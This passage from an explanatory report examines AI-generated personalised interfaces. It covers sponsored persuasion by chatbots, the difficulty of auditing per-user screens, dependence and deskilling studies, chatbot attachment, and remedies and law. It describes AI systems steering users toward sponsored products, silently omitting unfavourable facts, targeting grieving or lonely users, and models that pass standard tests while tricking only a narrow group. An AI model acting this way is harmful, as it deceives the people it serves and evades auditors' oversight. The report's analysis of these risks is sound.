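The chatbot's words had a large effect, and putting books first had little. This is evidence against the claim that an interface steers people mainly through the order of its options. However, participants could easily swipe past the first few books, and the researchers did not test stronger measures, such as removing options or making it tiresome to refuse.

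Most participants seemed content with their book. They could exchange it for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the rest. The finding may not apply when a lender pays to promote a loan that nobody would otherwise choose.

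The labels barely helped, since people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose them more than half the time. Perhaps the chatbot gave them good reasons, or perhaps knowing about an influence isn't enough to resist it.

Companies have an incentive to build such systems. Salvi and colleagues point out that AI models are expensive to run and that their use has grown faster than the revenue from them. Major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, although some in the industry once called advertising in chat a "last resort". Advertisers would have an audience there, since between 30% and 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a finding that people often fail to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, and trust the chatbot less when it discloses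 them. A company that discloses its advertisements could therefore lose users' trust while a competitor that hides them keeps it.

On an ordinary results page, an advertisement is a separate item that people can learn to skip and software can block. When a model generates the whole page, it can promote a product without adding anything that looks like an advertisement. Suppose someone asks for a comparison of three vacuum cleaners, and the sponsored one is the noisiest. The model could produce an accurate table of price, weight and suction that leaves out noise.

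Subscriptions create a milder version of the same problem. A company funded by monthly fees has no sponsor to please, but it profits when people stay subscribed, so it may profit from interfaces that form habits. These incentives don't prove that any current assistant manipulates its users, and a company caught manipulating its users could lose many of them.

### Why unique screens are hard to check

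Fear of being caught is a weaker deterrent when few people can detect manipulation. When a shop shows everyone the same page, a customer who finds a trick can post a picture of it, and others can confirm they saw it too. Researchers could survey about 11,000 shopping websites for deceptive designs because their browsers loaded roughly what a customer would see. If a model generates each page, a customer comparing vacuum cleaners can't tell whether other people's tables had the noise column missing from hers. Even if she found someone whose table did, the difference might be due to chance, because a model's output varies between runs.

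Auditors face the same problem on a larger scale. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that most audits use simulated conversations with a system that has no memory of the user. That method worked for older systems that selected from a fixed set of results, because an auditor could repeat a test and list the outcomes. A personalised generator behaves differently with each person and keeps changing as it learns about them. Users change too. Cha imagines someone who at first welcomes food suggestions based on their culture but later finds them reductive, so even the user's own verdict may depend on when an auditor asks.

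Suppose a system uses a trick on 2% of its users. If an auditor opens $n$ test accounts that resemble a random sample of users, the chance of seeing the trick at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

The chance is about 33% with 20 accounts and 87% with 100, so the auditor can raise it by using more accounts. But if the system uses the trick only on people whose messages suggest they have recently lost a partner, and no test account has such a history, the chance is zero however many accounts there are. The models that Williams and colleagues trained passed standard tests for much the same reason.

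Test accounts are easier to study at scale than real users, but they lack real histories and usually follow fixed rules. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes letting AI agents run the accounts. A researcher could give two agents the same history except for age and compare what the platform shows them. This would help find differences that depend on traits the researcher has thought of. It would be less useful for estimating how often people fall for a trick, because deceptive designs steered agents more than twice as often as people in *DECEPTICON*.

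Software could also watch for manipulation on the user's behalf. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a companion that uses a language model to detect manipulative messages during a conversation, but warns that people who recognise manipulation may still not resist it. Such a tool can flag content on the screen more easily than information the interface has left out.

Millions of different screens can come from the same standing instructions and training objective, which are held inside the company. The company can also keep a copy of every screen it generates. With those records, an auditor could check whether the noise column tends to disappear when the sponsor's product is loud. The customer can't detect this pattern because she sees only her own table, and everything in it is true. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* makes a similar point about medical answers, where the aims and omissions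 of a privately configured system are harder to inspect than the order of a results page.

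## Do users become dependent on AI-generated interfaces?

A customer who suspects that an interface is steering her can stop using it, unless she has come to depend on it. She may depend on it because she has lost the skill to work without it, because she no longer has an alternative, or because she is attached to it, and each of these needs a separate test. For example, a teacher who has spent two years tracking payments for school trips with generated lists could depend on them for any of these reasons.

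| Kind of dependence | Test | The teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Can the person still do the task unaided? | Can she find the unpaid families in an ordinary spreadsheet? |
| Lost alternatives | Can the person move to another provider or a standard tool? | Can she take her records and settings with her? |
| Attachment | Does the person suffer when the system goes away? | Would she grieve for it, or only be annoyed? |

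Someone can fail one test and pass the others. The teacher may have no attachment to the software and still remember her spreadsheet commands, but be unable to stop using it because it holds the records of three classes.

### When reliance does harm

People rely on maps, writing and electricity, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, the teacher can safely forget how to filter a column, but she needs to remember that some families pay in cash, or she won't notice when the list is wrong.

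How often the system fails also matters. Suppose a generated tool saves a user 10 minutes a day over 200 working days a year, but she loses two hours each day it is down because she has forgotten the old method. She still saves time overall unless it fails on more than 15 days a year.

That calculation overstates the tool's benefit in some cases, because a single failure can do far more harm than the loss of two hours, for instance if a doctor misses a cancer. The supplier's power also matters. No company controls the alphabet, but a software company whose customers can't leave can raise its price or let the quality slip. Electricity companies could do the same, which is one reason governments regulate them.

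### Programmers who learned with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning. In this experiment at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

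The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or repair most of their code averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. But these groups had only two to seven members each. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked more and learned more. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group would remember a month later. Low scores also meant that programmers had failed to gain a new skill, not that they had lost one they already had.

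Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with fractions. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 people analyzed), one group had access to GPT-5 for 11 problems and then lost it for the last three. That group got 71% of those three right, compared with 77% for people who had worked without AI throughout.

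Most of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on a test beforehand, which makes it less likely that those who got answers were just worse at fractions, but they may have been less interested. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the drop could be due to people who saw no reason to try once they no longer had AI.

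### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine offers evidence about skills that people already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after they have worked with it. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues counted how often 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies.

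The comparison covered only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and after the centres introduced software that detects possible growths. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the periods weren't randomly assigned, so differences in the patients or the season could account for some of it.

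A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 didn't find a decline in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres during a colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
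|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients had changed too. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they used AI.

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. Among experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). A fall in the odds of about a fifth would fit both. The Norwegian trial also wouldn't show whether doctors missed adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres. And AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in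 an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, reported better later performance after training with AI. Together, these studies are weak evidence that experts lose skill, considerably weaker than the evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work.

### Delegating a task and easing it

People who delegated the task itself, such as the programmers who pasted in finished code, had the worst results. An interface that only makes a task easier leaves the thinking to the user. Supple's dialog boxes were easier to operate, but the users still decided what to click. The colonoscopy software is in between, since it points something out and the doctor decides what to do about it.

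A generated interface can help a user make a decision or make it for her. Suppose someone asks for help choosing a loan. A page with a slider that shows how the total cost changes with the length of the loan leaves the choice to her, and might teach her something about interest. If the page instead shows one loan and an "Apply" button, the system has chosen for her. Both pages would feel easy to use, so she may not notice how much of the decision she has handed over.

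The results on programming and fractions therefore apply much more to the second page than to the first. A person who uses pages like the first for years would probably forget only how to operate ordinary software, such as which menu holds a command. None of these experiments tested for that loss, which would require taking a generated interface away from long-term users and giving them a standard program.

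### What it costs to leave

Losing skill with ordinary software matters if users want or need to go back to it. Switching to a competitor's generator can also be difficult, because the new system starts with no information about them.

Suppose a rival product would save the teacher five minutes a week, but she would first have to spend four hours teaching it what her current product has already learned about her. She would need 48 weeks to recover that time. Her current provider can therefore keep her even if its product is somewhat worse, without doing anything underhand. The margin grows as the product learns more about her, because she would give up a better-fitting interface by leaving.

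How much she gives up depends on what the system has learned. Layout preferences are quick to replace, since Peng and colleagues' eight questions take only a few minutes. Facts gathered over years, such as which families pay in instalments or which parent to write to, are much harder to replace, partly because she may not remember what she told the system.

Some profiles would also be useless elsewhere. In Peng and colleagues' system, her profile would be a list of weights on earlier users' choices. A rival system without those choices couldn't use the weights, though it could learn from her own eight answers if she kept them. Rules in plain words, like the ones Maru stores, would be easier to reuse. But a different model might interpret "keep it simple" differently and give her a different interface.

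### Taking a memory elsewhere

People can already move part of what a chatbot has learned about them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to import memories from other providers and how to export Claude's to back them up or move them elsewhere. Importing works on free and paid plans. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, the user copies a prompt supplied by Claude into ChatGPT, then pastes ChatGPT's reply into Claude.

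Google added an import tool to Gemini on 26 March 2026, according to MemoryBase's *How to Share Context Between ChatGPT and Claude (2026 Methods)* (2026). As of May, OpenAI had no equivalent. MemoryBase offers the plausible explanation that companies trying to win users from the market leader have more reason to build an import tool than the leader does. However, MemoryBase sells a tool for carrying memories between chatbots, so it has an interest in making the official routes look inadequate.

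The transfer is also incomplete. MemoryPlugin's *How to Transfer ChatGPT Memory to Another Chat or AI Model*, from another company that sells such a tool, points out that Claude's import is a one-time copy that doesn't include chat history, projects or custom instructions. Memories that ChatGPT forms later aren't transferred. The user also gets only what the old model writes when she asks what it remembers, and she can't easily tell what it left out.

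The gap is wider for a generated interface. A user could give a new provider a page of text saying that she trains for half-marathons and dislikes clutter, but that wouldn't transfer the fitness tracker her old provider generated, the months of runs recorded in it or the layout she is used to. A legal right to move her data might cover the runs, but probably not the layout.

### When the standard tool is the unfamiliar one

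People used to generated interfaces may also have to use a program that everybody at work shares. Suppose a young man who has only ever used generated screens takes a job in a hospital's supplies office. The stock system has fixed menus, required fields, and separate buttons for saving and sending an order. His colleagues picked up such conventions from dozens of earlier programs without noticing, but he has to learn them all at once, on a system where pressing the wrong button could send a large order he only meant to save.

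This is a prediction, and there are reasons to think the difficulty would pass. Most people learn what a drop-down menu is within days. AI can also help people use fixed programs, as DOMSteer did. The hospital might also let him put a generated screen on top of its stock system, but then his colleagues could no longer help him by looking over his shoulder.

However, individual users can't always keep their alternatives open. If most of a bank's customers come to use generated screens, the bank may stop maintaining its ordinary website. Even someone who had kept up her skill with the old site would then lose it. Similarly, people who still know how to use paper maps have had trouble buying them.

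### Do people become attached?

The best evidence on attachment comes from studies of people talking to chatbots. None of these studies included generated interfaces, so their findings apply only to the extent that an interface also talks or has something like a personality.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After the first week, average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

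People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so a bad month could have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. A less expected result was that, among heavy users, conversations on impersonal topics, such as how history shaped technology, were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones. People may therefore become dependent on a system that they use only for information.

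To look for dependence in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues had a model rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe attachment appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,200 and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500. Reliance counted as severe if the user seemed unable to function without the AI, for instance by saying they couldn't get through the day. Milder reliance, such as habitual checking, appeared in about 1 conversation in 150. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person had no other support or had rejected it.

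These are rates per conversation, and the rate per person could be higher or lower. Dependent people may have dozens of conversations a day, which would inflate the figure, but they may mention the dependence in only one, which would lower it. The study couldn't track individuals across conversations. It also covered only one company's chatbot, and two of its four authors worked for that company.

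### Is it the memory or the manner?

A later trial helps separate two features that a personal interface might combine. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how much it sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, confiding and claiming experiences of its own. They separately varied whether it could remember earlier conversations.

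The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also became less appealing with time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of dependence.

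Memory had little effect on attachment overall, although people noticed it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend. The small effect on attachment is mildly reassuring about interfaces that know a lot about their users, since it suggests that attachment comes more from how a system behaves than from what it has stored. However, the model had only four weeks of short chats to remember, which is much less than years of email.

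Reactions to withdrawn products also suggest that people bond with a character more than with an interface. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," even though the ChatGPT interface was still there. In a study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users of Replika, a companion chatbot, expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their companion, but to mourn the companion more. Losing a generated budget planner would presumably be closer to losing the app, unless the planner had a name and a personality.

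### Two weeks without AI

The most direct way to test whether people suffer without a system is to take it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. A random half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites for both groups.

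On average, the people who went without the AI for two weeks did not differ significantly from the other group in emotional state or working hours. They became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the AI. A tool that spares people from asking for help may therefore also reduce their contact with other people, which fits what Twidale observed about office workers who learn from one another.

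The study probably missed the most dependent users, since everyone in it had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. Participants may also have got less done in the same working hours. Still, 81% of those in the two-week group who finished the study kept to the ban throughout, so most of these regular users could manage without AI for that long.

Heavy use is also not a reliable sign of dependence, since someone may use an interface all day at work because it is a good tool. Loneliness fell no further among people who had used ChatGPT for more hours a day, though it fell further among those who had had an account longer. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) likewise found that young adults' own reports of being dependent on AI did not match measures based on time.

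### Dependence that makes people more independent

A well-fitted interface can also free people from depending on others. The clearest case is still the woman in Gajos and colleagues' pilot who could do certain tasks only with an interface fitted to her. She would have failed the test for lost alternatives, since she couldn't have gone back to the standard tool. But the fitted interface didn't cause this, because she had never been able to do those tasks with the standard tool.

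These studies are good evidence that fitting an interface to someone's abilities lets them do more alone. But they were small, and they measured speed and errors in dialog boxes, not how independently people lived. They are also weak evidence about people who already do well with standard software and so have an alternative to lose.

For someone like her, the main danger is that the product will be withdrawn. If the company discontinued it the next year, she would be back where she started, or worse off if her employer had meanwhile stopped paying for an assistant because she no longer seemed to need one. She has more reason than most users to want a copy of her profile that another system can read.

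The finding about loneliness also looks different for someone who can't operate her bank's website. The people in Zhao and colleagues' study who asked a relative for a recipe could have found one without help, but she has to ask someone to use the site for her and let them see her balance. She may well prefer to do her banking alone and ring her sister about something else.

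## What could protect shared experience and user control?

A woman whose personalized interface lets her do her banking without help may still need to call the bank. If the person who answers has never seen a screen like hers, neither can tell the other where to look. Several remedies would let her keep her interface and still give other people something they can see, check or refer to.

### A common core

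Designers could keep part of every screen the same and personalise the rest. A bank's customers would all see the same account names and a button marked "Stop my card", and each payment would have the same reference number wherever it appeared. The system could still generate a spending chart for one customer and larger type for another. The same approach works for content. Two generated summaries of a council's plan for the high street could both quote the plan on who may still drive there.

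A common core of controls would help people form habits and help one another, but the evidence for this is indirect. Findlater and McGrenere's results favour keeping the most useful controls in fixed positions, and the Xerox meeting room showed the value of shared windows. Neither project measured whether a fixed core makes it easier to help someone whose other controls differ.

The core won't suit everyone. A blind customer, for example, has no use for a rule that the button is always at the top right. So the core should probably standardize each control's name and function, and let its size and position vary. Component libraries already do part of this.

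### A standard version, and a link to one's own

People can't easily notice what a personal page leaves out. A button that opened the standard version would let the customer comparing vacuum cleaners see that the usual table has a column for noise.

To offer a standard version of a page, the company would have to generate it once, save it and show everyone the same copy. Switching off personal data would not be enough, because chance variation could still give two people different pages. Saving a shared copy would cost the company little per user when thousands of people make the same request, but there is no standard version to show for a request that only one person has ever made.

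Most people would press the button only if they already suspected something, so the system should also point out important differences itself, for example with a note that the standard table compares noise. The button can reveal what a company hides from one customer, but if a sponsor pays the company to remove the noise column from both versions, the button won't reveal the omission.

To show other people her version, a user needs a link to a saved copy of the finished page. If the link instead reran her request using the recipient's profile, the recipient would see a different page and both would believe they were looking at the same one, which is worse than having no link. The copy also needs a date, because some of its contents, such as a bus timetable, may become outdated.

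The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The Lisbon traveller's map is centred on a hotel that the system found in her email, and she may want to hide that before sending the map to a colleague. But if she is complaining to a regulator, she needs to prove that she hasn't altered the page, so the company would have to keep an original for comparison. Neither the button nor the link makes anybody look at anything. Saving a page requires only ordinary technology.

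### Shared seeds

Buttons and links help people who look for a common version. Sarkar suggests that systems could also give people the same thing without being asked. A generative model usually starts from a random number, called a seed. In principle, the same model given the same instructions and seed produces the same output. In a "shared-seed" mode, part of what each person receives would come from seeds that anyone can inspect, so many users would periodically see the same item. Sarkar compares the effect to that of an election or a national broadcast.

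A shared seed alone won't give two people the same film if the model combines it with their different profiles. The shared items would have to ignore the profiles, and then the company could simply make one film and send everybody a copy. A public seed would still be a useful check, because a company that had to use a number drawn in public couldn't secretly try thousands of seeds and pick the film that suited it best. But the company would still write the instructions, which have far more influence than the seed on what the film is about.

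A small amount of shared content would do a lot to protect shared experience. Suppose two strangers each receive ten items a day, nine of them private and one chosen at random from a public pool of 100. They would rarely receive the same item. If everyone got the same public item instead, they would have one in common every day, as many as they would have on average if all ten items were chosen at random from the pool.

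People would also need to know that others had received the item, perhaps from a label such as "Everyone in Leeds got this today". The private messages to the two tenants lacked this information. One item a day would fit each person less well, and people may skip it. A group of friends, rather than a whole city, could share a seed and would probably like the result better, but this would not give strangers a shared experience. Sarkar offers the idea as a speculative starting point for research and reports no test of it.

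### Measuring how much people share

Sarkar also suggests that platforms measure "sharedness", meaning how much of what a person reads and watches other people encounter too. There are several ways to calculate it. One is to take a group, such as the 20 people someone talks to most, and compute

$$S = \frac{\sum_i t_i f_i}{\sum_i t_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the time the person spends on item $i$ and $f_i$ is the fraction of the group who have seen the same item. Suppose a resident called Nadia spends two hours like this:

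| Item | Minutes | Contacts who have seen it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Detective series generated for her | 60 | 0 |
| National news programme | 30 | 6 |
| Page about the high street plan, generated for her | 20 | 0 |
| The council's own text of the plan | 10 | 10 |

Her score is (30 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5) / 120, or about 12%, so at a random minute of her evening, an average of about 12% of her contacts have seen what she is looking at.

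Other definitions produce very different scores. Two of her four items have reached at least one contact, so the score by item is 50%. Those two items took up 40 of her 120 minutes, so the score by time is 33%. A company that could choose its own definition would presumably report the 50%. It could also raise any of these scores by showing everybody the same long advertisement. Someone also has to decide whether two generated pages that quote the same paragraph count as the same item.

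To calculate the score, a company would need to know what Nadia's contacts watch, and they may not want to share that. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting groups of volunteers and estimating averages from them.

Sarkar's deeper objection to both the seeds and the measure is that they guarantee "co-exposure, not co-interpretation". Nadia and a neighbour might both read that the high street will be open "for access only", but she thinks residents can drive home while he thinks only delivery vans can enter. They would score perfectly on that item and still misunderstand each other. To detect this, researchers would have to ask pairs of people what the plan allows and compare their answers. But since both have read the same sentence, either can at least point to it when they find they disagree.

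### Messages that show what changed

When assistants rewrite messages, people can't point to the same sentence. Sarkar proposes translators that show where meaning is ambiguous or has been lost. For the engineer with "serious doubts about Friday", the manager's assistant could still shorten her message, but it would mark where it had softened her words and let him open the original message. The engineer could also see the version her manager had read and correct any mistakes in it.

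This would take people more time, which partly defeats the purpose of having an assistant. A reader who has asked for plain or friendly messages may soon ignore the marks, particularly if the assistant marks every changed comma. The assistant would have to mark only the changes that matter, such as a missing fact or a weaker warning, and it may misjudge which ones do.

Sarkar also points out a circularity. To show two people what a translation has lost, a translator needs words they both understand in the same way, and the original worry was that private media would erode those words. How much this matters depends on the kind of loss. The manager needs no special vocabulary to read "serious doubts". The two managers who agree to promote the most "loyal" employee are harder to help, because a note explaining how their meanings of loyalty differ would have to use words such as "trust" and "honesty",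 which they may also understand differently.

The translator could ask each of them to name an employee instead. Sarkar similarly suggests that people may need to cross the gap themselves, rather than just be shown it. Research on machine translation that Sarkar cites gives this some support, because the quality of a translation can matter less than the back-and-forth in which people work out what they mean.

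People could also learn to do this without software. Sarkar calls the skill "coordination literacy", the ability to notice when people in a conversation no longer share an understanding and to re-establish what everyone knows. It might mean asking for an example, repeating an instruction in one's own words, or asking "Which version did you read?" Pilots already repeat a controller's instructions back for this reason. Schools could teach such habits cheaply, but they only help people who remember to use them, and people have no reason to when a conversation seems to be going well. Sarkar also warns of a conflict of interest if the system that generates someone's media also trains them to evaluate it.

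### Letting users decide

Other remedies address manipulation, dependence and mistakes by giving users more control. The simplest is to start with a stable layout that users can change themselves, and have the system suggest changes without imposing them. It might ask, "You often ask about step-free routes. Show these first?" Most of Findlater and McGrenere's students preferred menus they had arranged themselves. But the DITTO study found that people often don't ask for changes, so a system that only waits for instructions will leave many of them with an interface that doesn't suit them.

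A visible profile would let people correct what the system has inferred. The traveller could open hers, find "avoids stairs", and change it to "only when travelling with my mother". This gives her control only if the system acts on the profile she sees. If the profile were a summary written for display, and hidden weights determined what she got, it would be worse than having no profile. She could check by deleting an entry and seeing whether her next map changes, though one trial would be inconclusive because the model's output varies randomly.

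Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that minority communities may need to edit a system's defaults more than others do, so they could end up doing the most unpaid work to make it usable.

Users should also be able to reverse changes. A history of layouts would let someone return to last Tuesday's screen, but the system would also have to forget the inference behind the change, or it would make the same change again. Restoring a layout can't reverse changes in the user, however. The old layout will feel dull to someone if six months of short clips have made her restless without them.

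Being able to move her profile to another provider would weaken the company's hold over her. Current import tools carry over some written memories. A fuller transfer would include her rules in plain words, her records and any tools she has kept. European data protection law gives people a right to take the data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from that data, which is most of a preference model. A portable profile would also reveal her weaknesses to a dishonest new provider.

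### Personalisation within bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue for allowing personalisation but limiting it. A model without personalisation isn't neutral, they point out, because developers usually tune its behaviour with ratings from a small group of paid workers, often fewer than 100. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and the resulting system gave priority to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A couple planning a Hindu wedding would be better served by a model that knew something about them.

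The same freedom could produce a model that reinforces someone's prejudices or exploits their weaknesses, so the 2023 paper divides decisions among three tiers. The last column applies the tiers to interfaces, which the paper does not discuss.

| Tier | What it covers | Who acts | A possible rule for interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Output that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence | The model's developer, following the law | No page may hide a legal right to cancel |
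| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The provider's own policies, such as giving several views on whether to legalise cannabis | The developer, or the company that builds the application | Every summary of a public plan links to the original |
| Three: tailored requirements | What the user wants, such as tone and style | The user | Large type and no charts |

A lower tier can't override a higher one, so a limit that the developer of a popular model sets will apply to every product built on that model. This gives the companies at the top a lot of power, which Kirk and colleagues call both an opportunity and a threat. They don't say which principles should determine what belongs in each tier, and they acknowledge that a system that keeps adapting and differs for each user is hard to oversee. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could also run an openly available model without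 these limits.

The framework is a proposal that its authors have not tried out. It is better suited to dealing with harmful outputs than with the loss of common ground. A regulator can look at a threatening message and ban it, but people could lose what they have in common through millions of private films that are each harmless. Preventing that would take a rule about everything a person sees, taken together, and it isn't clear that anyone should have the power to make one.

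### What the law covers

The law on these systems mostly protects individuals from being misled and does little to address what people have in common. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies where this undermines the person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

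The ban applies to any type of product, including an interface generated inside an assistant, but its threshold of significant harm limits what it covers. *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the example of a gambler who receives messages shaped by his repeated late-night sessions and timed for when he is most susceptible. That might meet the threshold, but a booking page that quietly adds an €18 breakfast almost certainly wouldn't.

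The EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower bar but covers fewer services. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. A platform here means a service that distributes its users' posts to the public, such as a social network, so a page an assistant makes for one person probably falls outside the rule. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone.

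On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, it was the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act and had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function and include risk assessments, independent audits and giving access to data. They expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the coming months.

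A vacuum cleaner comparison that ChatGPT builds from web results therefore probably falls under the Act, while a budget planner built from a user's bank records may not. Article 25 wouldn't apply to either, because it covers platforms and not search engines. A model that writes and lays out a whole answer also may not count as a recommender system. Even if it does, a version without profiling could still differ from one person to the next.

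The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would close much of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid businesses from designing their online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would seem to cover pages generated by an assistant, without requiring proof of significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

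The proposal also bans ten specific practices, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to this list without a new law, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also note that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer's decision, which matters for assistants whose only product is further use of the assistant. They leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

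The proposal is weaker on habit-forming designs. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that it and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay and some interactions with AI, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that it mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered but rejected having such features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the law.

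The proposal also omits a protection that matters more for personalised interfaces. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 bans only advertising that uses profiling to target known minors or that relies on sensitive data, such as health records. The more general rules might therefore have to cover an advertiser that had learned when someone was lonely. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force.

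Other countries have rules that address parts of the problem. China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics and to let users delete the tags assigned to them. The rules also cover algorithms that generate content. In the United Kingdom, the consumer regulator has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. The United States has no federal law specifically on manipulative interfaces, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent.

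The law comes closest to requiring content that is the same for every user in its rules on consumer information. Osborne Clarke notes that some jurisdictions may require withdrawal rights, cancellation terms and product warnings to stay fixed, so a company should keep its system from personalising them.

### Who would control the common version?

Requiring shared content can look paternalistic. If Nadia prefers her detective series to the national news, it isn't obvious why a regulator should interrupt it. Sarkar shares some of this unease, calling a mandate for more shared experience a "knee-jerk response" and warning against nostalgia for a time when everyone watched the same few broadcasts.

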